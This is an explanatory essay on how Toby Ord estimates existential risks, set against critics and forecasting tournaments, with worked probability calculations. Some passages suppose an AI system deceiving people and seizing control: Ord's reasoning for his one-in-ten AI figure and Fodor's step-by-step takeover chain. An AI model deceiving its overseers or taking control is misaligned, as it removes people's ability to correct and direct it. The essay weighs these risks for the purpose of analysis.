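# Toby Ord's method for estimating existential risks

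## What Ord's numbers measure and why he gives them

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University. His early work dealt with global health and poverty, and he helped to start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) is about the ways humanity could lose its whole future. It explains the science of each danger, from asteroids to engineered diseases, and offers tools for comparing and reducing them. Ord argues that humanity entered a uniquely dangerous period with the first atomic bomb, when its power to destroy itself outgrew its wisdom, and that within a few centuries it will either reach safety or lose its future. This thesis depends on how large the dangers are, which Ord estimates in a single table of probabilities for the next hundred years, with a total risk of one in six.

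Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also count. Even a new dark age would not count if humanity could recover from it. An existential risk is a risk, even a very small one, that threatens such a catastrophe.

The probabilities in the table are subjective. Each measures how strongly Ord believes, on the evidence he has, that the event will happen. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, contrast this with frequentist probability, which reflects how often something occurred in past observations. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident that way, but Ord has no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate his one in ten for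 artificial intelligence. Beard and colleagues add that anyone who states a subjective probability should still give reasons for it, so that other people can challenge or update it.

### The table

Ord estimates the chance that each cause will produce an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird (2020) lists the same numbers in a public database of such estimates.

| Cause | Chance within the next 100 years |
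|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
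| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **about 1 in 6** |

Anthropogenic risks are those that humans create. Ord counts "naturally" arising pandemics among them because air travel and other changes in society have altered how diseases start and spread. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) explains two of his vaguer labels. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, exhausted resources and lost biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

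The anthropogenic subtotal is more than a thousand times the natural one, which is why it matches the grand total after rounding. AI alone makes up more than half of the whole. (The rows add up to slightly more than one in six, since humanity can lose its future only once.)

### How to read an entry

Each entry is a forecast of what will happen, taking into account humanity's efforts to prevent it. Much work on existential risk instead assumes business as usual, where concern about the risks and spending on them stay at today's level. Beard and colleagues make that assumption for the 67 published estimates they survey, though they suspect it generally overstates the danger. Ord's own figure under business as usual is about one in three.

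In episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained why his estimate of one in six is half the one in three he gives for business as usual. The two largest risks, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technologies that were still immature, and he expected near misses to alarm people as those technologies grew more powerful. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, where humanity will probably take one out before pulling the trigger and could take out both with a serious effort. A reader who takes one in six as the risk under business as usual therefore underestimates that risk by half. Ord suggested that one in three might make the better headline, since it shows how much there is to gain. He kept one in six because business as usual is hard to define, as it could mean that effort stays level or that it keeps growing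 at its present rate, whereas people normally use a probability to mean a best guess at what will happen. He acknowledged the drawback that his estimate then depends partly on whether people follow the advice in his book.

Ord dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that point could be the last day to launch a deflection mission or to start storing enough food. If the climate passed such a point in 2090 and civilisation collapsed two centuries later, the catastrophe would count in this table.

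Even the best-understood row of Ord's table, the one for asteroid and comet impacts, involves a good deal of judgement. Ord reports that astronomers put the chance of a strike by an asteroid more than ten kilometres across at about one in 1.5 million in an average century. For the coming century the chance is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known asteroids of that size. Comets that large are about as likely to hit in an average century, and they are harder to detect and deflect. An expert would stand by all of this as science, but the table's figure of one in a million also depends on a judgement about whether people could survive the impact on stockpiled food. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he used the table to separate his own estimates from the scientific ones.

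### Why give numbers at all

Ord gives numbers mainly because words are too vague. He writes that a phrase such as "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent. His chapter on the Cuban Missile Crisis contains a good example, although he does not use it to make this point. President Kennedy later estimated the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even. Paul Nitze, an adviser to his war council, estimated it at 10 percent. If both men had only called the danger grave, their listeners could not have known that their estimates differed by a factor of three or more.

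In the interview Ord said it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write an entire book on these risks and describe them only qualitatively. Readers would not have known whether he meant one in a million, which he likened to the risk that makes people wear a seat belt on the way to the shops, or something much higher. He did not claim that anyone who reads his chapters must accept the figures. Beard and colleagues give the more practical reason that people need quantities to compare when they decide which risk to work on first, or whether to accept more of one risk for less of another.

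Ord also thinks some disagreements over the numbers matter less than they appear to. He puts the risk from AI at one in ten, while a sceptic might put it at one in 100. Ord argues that it would not take much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other, and that a risk of either size would be a key global priority.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supports the first half of that reply. One in 100 is odds of 1 to 99, and one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence raises the probability from one in 100 to one in ten if it is eleven times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. Raising it from 2 percent to 10 percent takes a ratio of about five and a half, and raising it from one in a million to one in ten takes a ratio of more than 100,000.

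The second half is weaker. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, objects that the size of the numbers matters because Ord claims that the present level of risk is uniquely high and that humanity cannot sustain it. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving four centuries is below 50 percent. At one in 100, it takes almost seventy centuries to fall that far, and Ord conceded in the interview that at 1 percent the dangerous period could go on for a very long time. Fodor's own estimates, as Aird records them, are 0.05 percent for unaligned AI and 0.0002 percent for extinction by an engineered pandemic. The AI estimate differs from Ord's by a factor of two hundred, which is too much to count as a minor disagreement, though Fodor warns against taking his estimates very seriously.

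### How precise the numbers are

In the table's caption, Ord says the entries show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". These statements mean essentially the same thing, since half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. For AI, this gives a range of roughly 3 to 30 percent.

Aird found this surprisingly confident, because he thought doubt about the order of magnitude might remain reasonable even after years of research. He acknowledged that the uncertainty varies between rows. There are data and fairly well-established models for asteroids. The AI figure is so high that the true risk could not be a hundred times greater, but it could easily be a hundred times smaller. Aird also suspected that the figure for other environmental damage was too high, since it equals the figure for nuclear war and is ten times that for natural pandemics,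 though he admitted he had no real argument for this.

Other people's estimates give Ord some support. Aird's database includes a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median answer was a 19 percent chance of extinction before 2100, close to Ord's total. It also includes an estimate of about 1 percent for existential risk this century from Will MacAskill, a close colleague who founded effective altruism with Ord. That is about a seventeenth of Ord's figure, though the two had read much the same evidence. The match with the conference survey is also weak evidence because, as Aird warns, many of these estimators had seen one another's figures.

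How well Ord's estimates rank the risks depends on how large their errors are. If each estimate is within a factor of three, AI remains a larger risk than nuclear war even if the AI estimate is too high and the nuclear estimate too low, at about 3 percent against 0.3 percent. If each could be off by a factor of ten, the two risks could be equal. The AI estimate is also the highest, and the highest estimate in a ranking is the most likely to be too high (a tendency known as the optimiser's curse). With either margin of error, the difference between one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 50 for "other" risks means very little.

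Aird also found it unclear what the largest entry, the one in ten for "unaligned artificial intelligence", measures. An "unaligned" AI might be a system that does not try to do what its operators want, one that tries but makes a disastrous mistake, or one that faithfully serves a tyrant. It might also be one that follows the values people profess when those values are mistaken, or one that does its job and, as a side effect, upsets the balance between nuclear powers. Ord mainly discusses the first case, in which a system seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future run by machines. Aird could not tell whether the one in ten covers all of these or only some, with the others left out as negligible or not estimated. Any risk left out as negligible would have to be very small, since the table includes a risk of one in a billion. A dictatorship that AI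 made permanent could fall under "unaligned artificial intelligence" or under the dystopias in "other anthropogenic risks", so someone who disagrees with either figure first has to guess where Ord counted it.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Aird. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should give no weight to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to point to a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one being forecast. But they think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to reason from a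 theory. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of small impacts to work out how often to expect large asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates made this way "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They argue that no feasible track record could justify trusting that judgement, because it wouldn't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare catastrophes. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage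 point. If the floor is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It grows as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. When ε is 0.01, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

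Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do must be able to justify the restriction to them, and that a hunch is not enough. They do not object to putting probabilities on unique events, or to forecasting as an academic pursuit. Their essay concerns only AI, but the argument also applies to at least one other row of Ord's table. He gives unforeseen risks a probability of one in 30, although they cannot have a reference class even in principle.

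The evidence they rely on most is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, some were experts on particular risks and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accuracy on questions up to about two years ahead. The organisers paid them for persuading one another as well as for forecasting, but few changed their minds. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median expert put human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For extinction by AI, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, and the experts' upper quartile was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

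These figures are not directly comparable with Ord's, which are higher partly because they cover collapse and dystopia as well as extinction and run two decades longer. The broader scope and longer period do not explain why the superforecasters ranked the risks differently from Ord. They thought extinction by nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen, while Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war.

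The tournament report also contained a reason to doubt that numbers are clearer than words. When the researchers asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as "one in so many", the answers were about a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. One of the institute's staff thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament had not tested this.

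Later work has not narrowed the range. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the questions that divided them. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. By mid-2025, the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy did not correlate with how much long-term risk a person saw. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI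 would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This counts against the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI is moving, but it is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would end in catastrophe.

Ord's best reply is that he offered the table only as a statement of what he believes, next to chapters that give his reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to publish their evidence and reasoning. He can also say that a government acts on some view of the odds whether or not anybody writes it down. A reader who commented on their essay made the similar point that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about an event with no reference class.

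Ord can also argue from the sceptics' own figures. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about one in 260, nearly forty times his estimate for all natural risks together. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even this may be a vast overestimate, and nothing in the tournament can rule that out. Still, the figure is enough to justify research and precautions that are cheap or useful in any case, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour such policies too. But whether a costly restriction on AI is justified can depend on whether the risk is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and informed people's estimates still differ by about a factor of a hundred.

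## How to set a number for a catastrophe that has never happened

There are no past human extinctions to count, but humanity has a long record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be far below 1 percent per century. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this argument, unlike a list of known hazards, also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

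### The limit on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how far below 1 percent the risk must be. They assume a constant annual extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and find the rates at which humanity's survival so far would be too unlikely to be plausible. At one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which lowers the one-in-ten limit to one in 870,000 a year.

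Over a century, these limits come to about one in 140, one in 870 and one in 8,700. Only the last is close to Ord's one in 10,000 for all natural risks combined, and it depends on the assumption that earlier human species are a fair guide to our own. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer some support for that assumption, since their limits are consistent with the extinction rates of mammals and the lifespans of other human species.

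But only survivors can look back, and even in a very dangerous world a lucky few would have a long history. To test how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before anyone could study the past. They model the step as a single chance event, an event that grows likelier with time, a series of events, and a process that takes a fixed number of years. If it is a single chance event, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however long the step typically takes. For example, if a species typically died out after 1,000 years and typically needed a million years to develop science, the few that succeeded would do so unusually fast, in about 1,000 years, and would see a short history. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a risk that high.

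The argument fails if the step takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because every observer would then see a long record whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since almost every biological and cultural process involves some chance. In the book, Ord avoids relying on theories about observers, but he admitted in the interview that some of them, if true, would be a problem for his arguments.

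None of this puts an upper bound on the risks that humans create, because early humans did not live with nuclear weapons or laboratories. Eighty-one years have passed since the first atomic bombs. By the same formula, at the one-in-ten threshold, surviving those years excludes only annual rates above 2.8 percent, which is equivalent to a 94 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. Humanity's survival therefore cannot show that anthropogenic risks are low, but Ord stressed that this does not make them high. Past restraint is similarly weak evidence about engineered diseases, since few people have ever had the means to make one and far more may soon have them.

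### Starting without a record

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, Ord starts from an overall impression of how likely it is and adjusts it to the evidence, rather than starting from a tiny probability and waiting for proof before raising it. He thinks the second approach is useful in scientific debate, where it guards against false positives and biased researchers, but is a poor way to decide what to believe. He said a person should take "a realistic stance on everything" rather than a sceptical one.

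People who start from different priors (the probabilities they hold before considering the evidence) usually reach similar estimates once they have seen enough of the same data. But nobody can observe a series of existential catastrophes, so the choice of prior still matters.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that if uncertainty is a reason for concern, people should worry most about whatever they understand least. Ord agreed that ignorance is not enough to justify concern. He worries about AI because humans control the planet through their mental abilities, and because a system that pursues a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them. He said he would be a lot less concerned without those arguments.

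Modesty can also make an estimate too high. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. He feels it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure of anything, so he puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. Ord reasoned similarly when he put the chance that people would lose control of the future, given AI smarter than humans, between 5 and 95 percent. He avoids the man's mistake only if his arguments about AI justify starting in that range.

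### Two worked estimates

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure for AI can be split into two parts. He saw a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50 percent matched surveys of AI researchers and of the public, as well as Ord's own knowledge of the field. Such surveys were unreliable. In one that he cites in the book, researchers gave an even chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061, but those asked about every occupation gave 2138. He had even less evidence for the 20 percent. He pointed out that the people trying to give AI human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so he thought it hard to be more than 80 percent confident of a good outcome.

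Ord's one-in-ten estimate is also the mean of the broad range of values he has in mind for the true risk, so it depends mostly on the high values. Someone who considered 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 29 percent equally likely would report about 10 percent. This is why Ord says uncertainty usually makes a risk look worse, and why a little new evidence could change his largest estimates the most.

Ord has no sequence of steps whose probabilities he can multiply for unforeseen risks, so he asks how well people 50 or 100 years ago could have named what now look like the greatest dangers of the following century. The few who tried did not do well, so he puts the risk from dangers that nobody has thought of at one in 30, a fifth of his total of one in six. He finds it harder to say why the figure should not be higher. One reason he gives is that humanity may get better at reducing risks of every kind,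 including those it cannot yet name.

### What has changed since 2020

Experts now expect AI to match humans much sooner than they did when Ord made his estimate. MacAskill, who used to be sceptical, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. As an illustration, and not as Ord's view, if the first factor is now close to 1 and the second is still 20 percent, the product is close to 20 percent. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the second factor, which had weaker support to begin with. If better safety research had cut that factor to 10 percent, the product would still be about one in ten.

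In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of the risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and changes in pandemics and AI had raised those risks in some ways and lowered them in others. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much.

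Ord uses climate change to show two ways an estimate can fall. Humanity had reduced its emissions below the business-as-usual level, which lowered the risk itself. Climate scientists had also narrowed their likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the worst outcomes had always been less likely than people feared. Shorter AI timelines are partly a discovery of this second kind, but they also result from companies spending heavily to build the technology faster.

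The nuclear risk rose because Russia invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, pulled out. On pandemics, Ord weighed the weak performance of health institutions against the arrival of several Covid vaccines within a year (the previous record was ten years).

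On AI, Ord welcomed the new interest from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He was also somewhat reassured by language models, because they learn a great deal about human values from human writing and are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals). Developers have since turned them into agents on a large scale, which makes them less reassuring.

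### MacAskill's prior

MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, argues for a far lower prior than Ord's. He asks how likely it is that this century is when extra resources could do the most for the long-run future. He assumes civilisation could last at most a trillion years and gives it a 0.01 percent chance of lasting that long, which alone makes its expected future a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is one in a million, or one in 100,000 if only centuries in the first tenth of history could be the most influential.

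MacAskill does not think the evidence can make up the difference. People living through the rise of a great religion, the industrial revolution or the world wars could also have believed they were at the turning point of history. If even one ordinary century in a hundred gives people that impression, the impression can multiply the odds by at most 100, from one in 100,000 to only one in 1,000.

Ord replied in the interview that MacAskill spreads the probability too evenly. An early extinction rules out a later one, so the prior should fall over time. He also objected that extinction this century would make it the most important century, so giving that status a prior of one in a million implies almost no chance of extinction this century. But that prior assumes humanity will last a million centuries, which is already a guess about how soon it will die out. MacAskill corrected his post in March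 2020 to say that the prior of 1/n is conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries. The condition matters because a catastrophe this century would make n small.

For his own prior, Ord uses reasoning like Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n trials, its chance of happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). If the trials are 2,000 centuries, the chance is about one in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people, or years of human life. About 5 percent of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which gives him a prior not far from one in 20. The choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of about 100. Counting people seems more reasonable for dangers that people create, but the rule doesn't specify which unit to use.

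He then showed what happens to someone who is 90 percent sure of MacAskill's approach and 10 percent sure of his:

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/20 ≈ 1/200

Even a little trust in Ord's prior is enough to determine the result. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 would raise a prior of one in 200 to about one in three, but a prior of one in a million to only one in 10,000. These figures are probabilities that a century is the most important one, not estimates of existential risk, since a century could also be the most important because humanity finally made itself safe.

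MacAskill's position had softened by the time of Ord's interview. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that reasoning from the details of a situation had lately predicted events better than expecting old trends to continue. His examples were the spread of Covid, when vaccines would arrive, solar power and AI. He had tracked this only informally, and he noted that superforecasters do not share many of his current views.

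### Fodor's longer chains

Fodor reaches his much lower figures by dividing each catastrophe into more steps. For extinction by an engineered pandemic he requires that a sufficiently deadly pathogen can exist (1 percent), that people become able to make it this century (10 percent), that someone makes and releases it (20 percent), that public policy fails in every major country (10 percent) and that medicine fails too (10 percent):

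0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

He gives the first step such a low probability because a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to leave fewer than 7,000 alive. The deadliest one he knows of that spreads easily between people, Zaire ebolavirus, kills about 90 percent. Ord's figure also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which would require somewhat fewer deaths.

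For AI, Fodor's steps are that people build a system able to outperform them at essentially everything (50 percent), that it gains the power to take over (10 percent), that it has a reason to (10 percent), and that it then destroys humanity or keeps control for good (10 percent):

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor doubts that intelligence alone brings power. Ord mentions Stalin and Hitler as individuals who gained control of a large part of the world, but they took over existing organisations by winning followers. Fodor also doubts that an advanced AI must try to maximise a reward, or that its goals would stay fixed. He gives the first step the same probability as Ord does, so they disagree only about what follows, which Ord puts at 20 percent and Fodor at 0.1 percent.

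Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can give too low an estimate, because getting through one step often makes getting through the next more likely. titotal recalls that the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of the presidential nomination in 2015, by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver had probably not allowed for this effect, and Trump won the nomination. Fodor says each of his probabilities takes the earlier steps as given, but a few still look low. He gives an AI with both the power and the motive to take over only a 10 percent chance of keeping control, though it might well do so. Changing that figure to 90 percent raises his AI estimate ninefold, to 0.45 percent. Vaccine makers would also be more likely to fail against a disease that every government had failed to stop than against most others.

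Fodor's method makes it easy to find the step one disagrees with. He complains that Ord never explains how he derived his estimates, and in the interview Ord explains this only for AI. Ord expects a high risk from engineered pandemics because someone may deliberately design a disease to kill as many people as possible, but he gave no calculation that leads to one in 30.

### The optimiser's curse

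The optimiser's curse arises, even without a bias towards alarm, because a threat is more likely to reach the top of a list if the error in its estimate is upward. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates how large this effect could be. Each of 100 threats gets a true probability of at least one in ten million, drawn from a power law in which raising a probability threshold tenfold leaves a tenth as many threats above it. Each estimate is then wrong by a random factor, which is no more than 100 in either direction about two-thirds of the time. In one run, the top-ranked threat had an estimated 6.64 percent chance of ending humanity, but its true chance was 0.00002 percent. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

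The result varies enormously with the settings:

| Settings | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Standard | about 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1,000,000 times |
| More high risks (power-law exponent 1.5, not 2) and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude, not 2 | more than 100 times |
| Fewer high risks (exponent 3), 1,000 threats and errors of 3 orders of magnitude | about 1 trillion times |

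When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the most dangerous one. That changes if some estimates are more speculative than others. In another simulation, titotal gave the estimates for half the threats errors of one order of magnitude and the other half errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but the well-studied threat was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, so if he is much less certain about AI, nuclear war could actually be the greater risk.

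Several readers attributed the result to the simulation's assumptions. dan.pandori commented on titotal's post that the range of true risks is too narrow and the range of errors too wide. Jack_S objected that the simulation leaves out almost all high-probability threats and doesn't let the researcher learn from evidence. The arithmetic supports Jack_S's first point. Under the standard settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 10 percent or more is about one in 10,000. A simulated researcher who arrives at Ord's figure for AI has almost certainly made a mistake, but only because the simulation includes almost no risks that high.

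titotal concedes that the power law is the likeliest part to be wrong. It fits the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, but it may not fit the probabilities of different kinds of catastrophe. Jim Buhler, another commenter, noted that someone who compares health charities knows roughly how effective such programmes tend to be, and so can tell when a result is too good to be true. He doubted that anyone has a similar prior that extends to existential risk.

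A simple correction shows how much depends on that prior. Suppose that a researcher estimates a risk at one in ten, and that both the prior and the error follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The corrected logarithm is then an average of the estimate's logarithm and the prior's, each weighted by one over the square of its spread. If the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, the one in ten becomes:

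| Typical error in the estimate | Prior centred on 1 in 1,000 | Prior centred on 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3) | about 1 in 25 | about 1 in 100 |
| One order (a factor of 10) | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Two orders (a factor of 100) | about 1 in 400 | about 1 in 100,000 |

If the typical error is the factor of three that Ord allows for his own estimates, the risk is at least 1 percent under either prior. If it is titotal's factor of 100, the risk could be as low as one in 100,000. Both the typical error and the prior are matters of judgement, because nobody can check an estimate for AI against past cases.

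## How to correct a very low estimate for errors in its argument

Scientists can calculate the risk from some dangers, though not from AI, using established science, and the result may be so low that the danger seems safe to ignore. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn against taking such a figure at face value, because it is the probability of the catastrophe assuming the argument behind it is sound. Even careful experts make mistakes, and the chance that they have made one can be far larger than the probability they calculated.

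Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The experts supply only P(X|A). Suppose they put it at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

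The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

A proof that a catastrophe is impossible needs the same correction, since it only sets P(X|A) at zero. The physicist Adrian Kent reviews several such cases in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), including one from Los Alamos in the 1940s. Konopinski and his co-workers gave convincing reasons why an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, but admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for.

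### How often arguments fail

One rough guide to P(not A) is how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical articles, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. The researchers who measured it estimated that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted, though they add that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer errors.

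For a better estimate, they divide an argument into its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C). The theory is the general science, such as Newton's laws. The model applies it to a particular case, such as one asteroid's path, and the calculations produce the number. A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds:

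P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the theory has a 0.1 percent chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the argument as a whole has about a 2 percent chance of failing.

All three failures have happened before. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the physics of heat to put its age at between 20 and 40 million years. His theory was inadequate because he did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out reactions in lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

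Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they looked at hospitals, where staff also have strong reasons to get the numbers right but get doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have longer to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude more accurate. They suggest assuming that analysts make one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

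Risk analysts more often distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about inputs such as an asteroid's speed, from model uncertainty, which is doubt about how to represent the problem. An analyst can vary the inputs and try several models and still be wrong if all the models rely on the same flawed theory or the program contains a bug. Kelvin gave a range for the Earth's age, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper limit.

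### The collider cases

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet". This hypothetical clump of matter would convert the nuclei around it into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

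The comparison is inexact because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass straight through. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slower strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the number of supernovae limits how often this can happen. They concluded that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million.

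Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is 150,000 times the calculated limit.

Kent also found mistakes in how physicists interpreted the limits. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their limit of 2 in 100 million per decade allows about a 63 percent chance that it would destroy the Earth in that time. In the first version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's reviewers called even a limit of about one in 10,000 comfortable. They withdrew the remark after Kent objected, and based their case on theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets are impossible.

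Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a deeper flaw. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They used other evidence, including the survival of other planets and old stars, to estimate that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most once in a billion years. They took accelerators to be at most a thousandth as dangerous, which put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

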